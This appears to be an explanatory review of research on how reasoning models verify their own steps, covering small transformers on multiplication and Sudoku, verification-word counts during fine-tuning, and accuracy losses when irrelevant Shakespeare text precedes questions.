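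They tested the theory on transformers (the type of network behind language models) with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on multiplication and Sudoku. These networks used no ordinary language. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, a network could rewrite 17 × 24 + 0 as 17 × 20 + 68, and then as 17 × 0 + 408, labelling each step right or wrong. On harder problems similar to those in training, checking raised the accuracy of the 4- and 16-million-parameter networks but not of the smallest ones. Checking helped most when the network rarely rejected correct steps.

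Yu and colleagues also let the networks go back to earlier steps after several rejections. This helped in Sudoku, where a repeated digit in a row or column reveals a mistake, but not in multiplication, where finding the error requires recalculating the earlier steps.

### How checking changes during training

Learning to check can improve a model even when it does not check its answers. Yu and colleagues found that networks of the two smaller sizes multiplied more accurately after learning to label steps, even with checking switched off. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a language model only to verify solutions improved its problem solving about as much as training it to solve problems, with much shorter traces. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues trained models on traces with more checks, most of the improvement was in the models'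 first answers. A model that checks more after training may therefore be more accurate for reasons other than the corrections in its traces.

Reinforcement learning made Yu and colleagues' networks more accurate on familiar problems, but not better at checking overall. The trained networks rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. Rejecting right steps uses up attempts, which are limited during training, so accepting more steps, right or wrong, can help. When the training encouraged varied attempts, the networks also checked more often. Networks can therefore learn to check more often without getting better at telling right steps from wrong ones.

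In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked checking in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, as they trained it to imitate 20,480 mathematical traces. They counted words such as "check", "verify" and "confirm" per 1,000 tokens in its answers to programming problems and to GPQA-Diamond. Each pair of numbers gives the rate in correct answers, then in incorrect ones.

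| Training step | Programming accuracy | Testing words, right / wrong | GPQA accuracy | Testing words, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 3.3 / 2.0 | 41.8% | 3.3 / 3.0 |
| 10 | 38.4% | 1.7 / 3.7 | 42.8% | 4.4 / 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.8% | 10.8 / 1.9 | 28.3% | 8.0 / 2.9 |
| 40 | 37.4% | 10.1 / 5.1 | 39.2% | 8.3 / 3.6 |
| 160 | 48.3% | 11.0 / 4.8 | 52.7% | 6.6 / 3.9 |
| 640 | 55.1% | 6.7 / 4.0 | 63.3% | 6.1 / 5.3 |

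Ren and colleagues describe an early, unstable stage when traces are long and unproductive, and say that verification accompanies right answers more often after it. But the gap between right and wrong answers in testing words per 1,000 tokens was already widest at step 20, when accuracy was lowest, and on GPQA it had nearly closed by the end of training. At step 20 the model wrote very long responses that kept exploring dead ends, and such text may contain few testing words for its length. The comparison also mixes easy and hard questions, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty.

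The paper counts "wait" and "recheck" separately, as backtracking. On GPQA, these words were more common in wrong answers at every stage. At step 40, they appeared 25.7 times per 1,000 tokens in wrong answers and 14.7 times in correct ones. Whether checking goes with correct or wrong answers therefore depends on which words are counted as checking.

After the same training, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned the style and wrote about ten times as much on MATH-500 (16,800 tokens instead of 1,700), but its accuracy fell from 58.9% to 56.2%. Ren and colleagues measured how well each model predicted 11 of the training traces, and the larger model's advantage was mostly on words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check". The smaller model seems to have learned less about when to write them.

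### When irrelevant text reduces checking

Changing the prompt can make a model check less on the same problems, so difficulty stays constant. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed a long passage of Shakespeare before each question. The table shows accuracy and average tokens without and with the passage, on 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond.

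| Model | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 | 85.1% → 82.1% | 12,364 → 6,939 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 | 84.1% → 82.6% | 3,638 → 2,047 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 | 78.3% → 57.6% | 10,762 → 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 | 89.6% → 89.6% | 12,927 → 10,922 |
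| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 | 81.6% → 78.0% | 11,121 → 7,619 |

Every model wrote less, and accuracy fell in nine of the ten comparisons. In a closer test of two of the models, most of the accuracy loss came from medium and hard problems. But the drop in length was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. When an unrelated question and answer came before the GPQA question instead of Shakespeare, Gemini's traces shrank by 74% and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

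Much of the missing text was checking. In Qwen3-32B's traces on MATH-500, the part before the first candidate answer shrank by 12.4% and the part after it by 36.1%. To rule out differences between the traces themselves, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from traces and let the model continue with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt. With no Shakespeare, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases and wrote "wait" in 11%. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, those figures were 46% and 5%.

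It is harder to say how much of the lost accuracy came from the lost checks, because the irrelevant text may also have harmed the reasoning in other ways. Rodionov and colleagues took the shortened traces on the mathematics problems and added "Wait, let's check everything again":

| Model | Shortened trace | Check added, Shakespeare kept | Check added, Shakespeare removed | No Shakespeare from the start |
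|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% | 74.5% |

Asking for an extra check recovered only about a point while the Shakespeare passage was in the prompt. For Gemma, the same request recovered most of the loss once the passage was removed. The scores in the last column come from traces without a forced check and might have been slightly higher with one.

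Restoring the length of the traces did not close the accuracy gap either. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on examples with irrelevant text added. The model then wrote almost as much on MATH-500 with irrelevant text (2,806 tokens) as without it (2,869), but its accuracy was still 2.3 points lower with the irrelevant text, compared with 3.1 points lower before this training.
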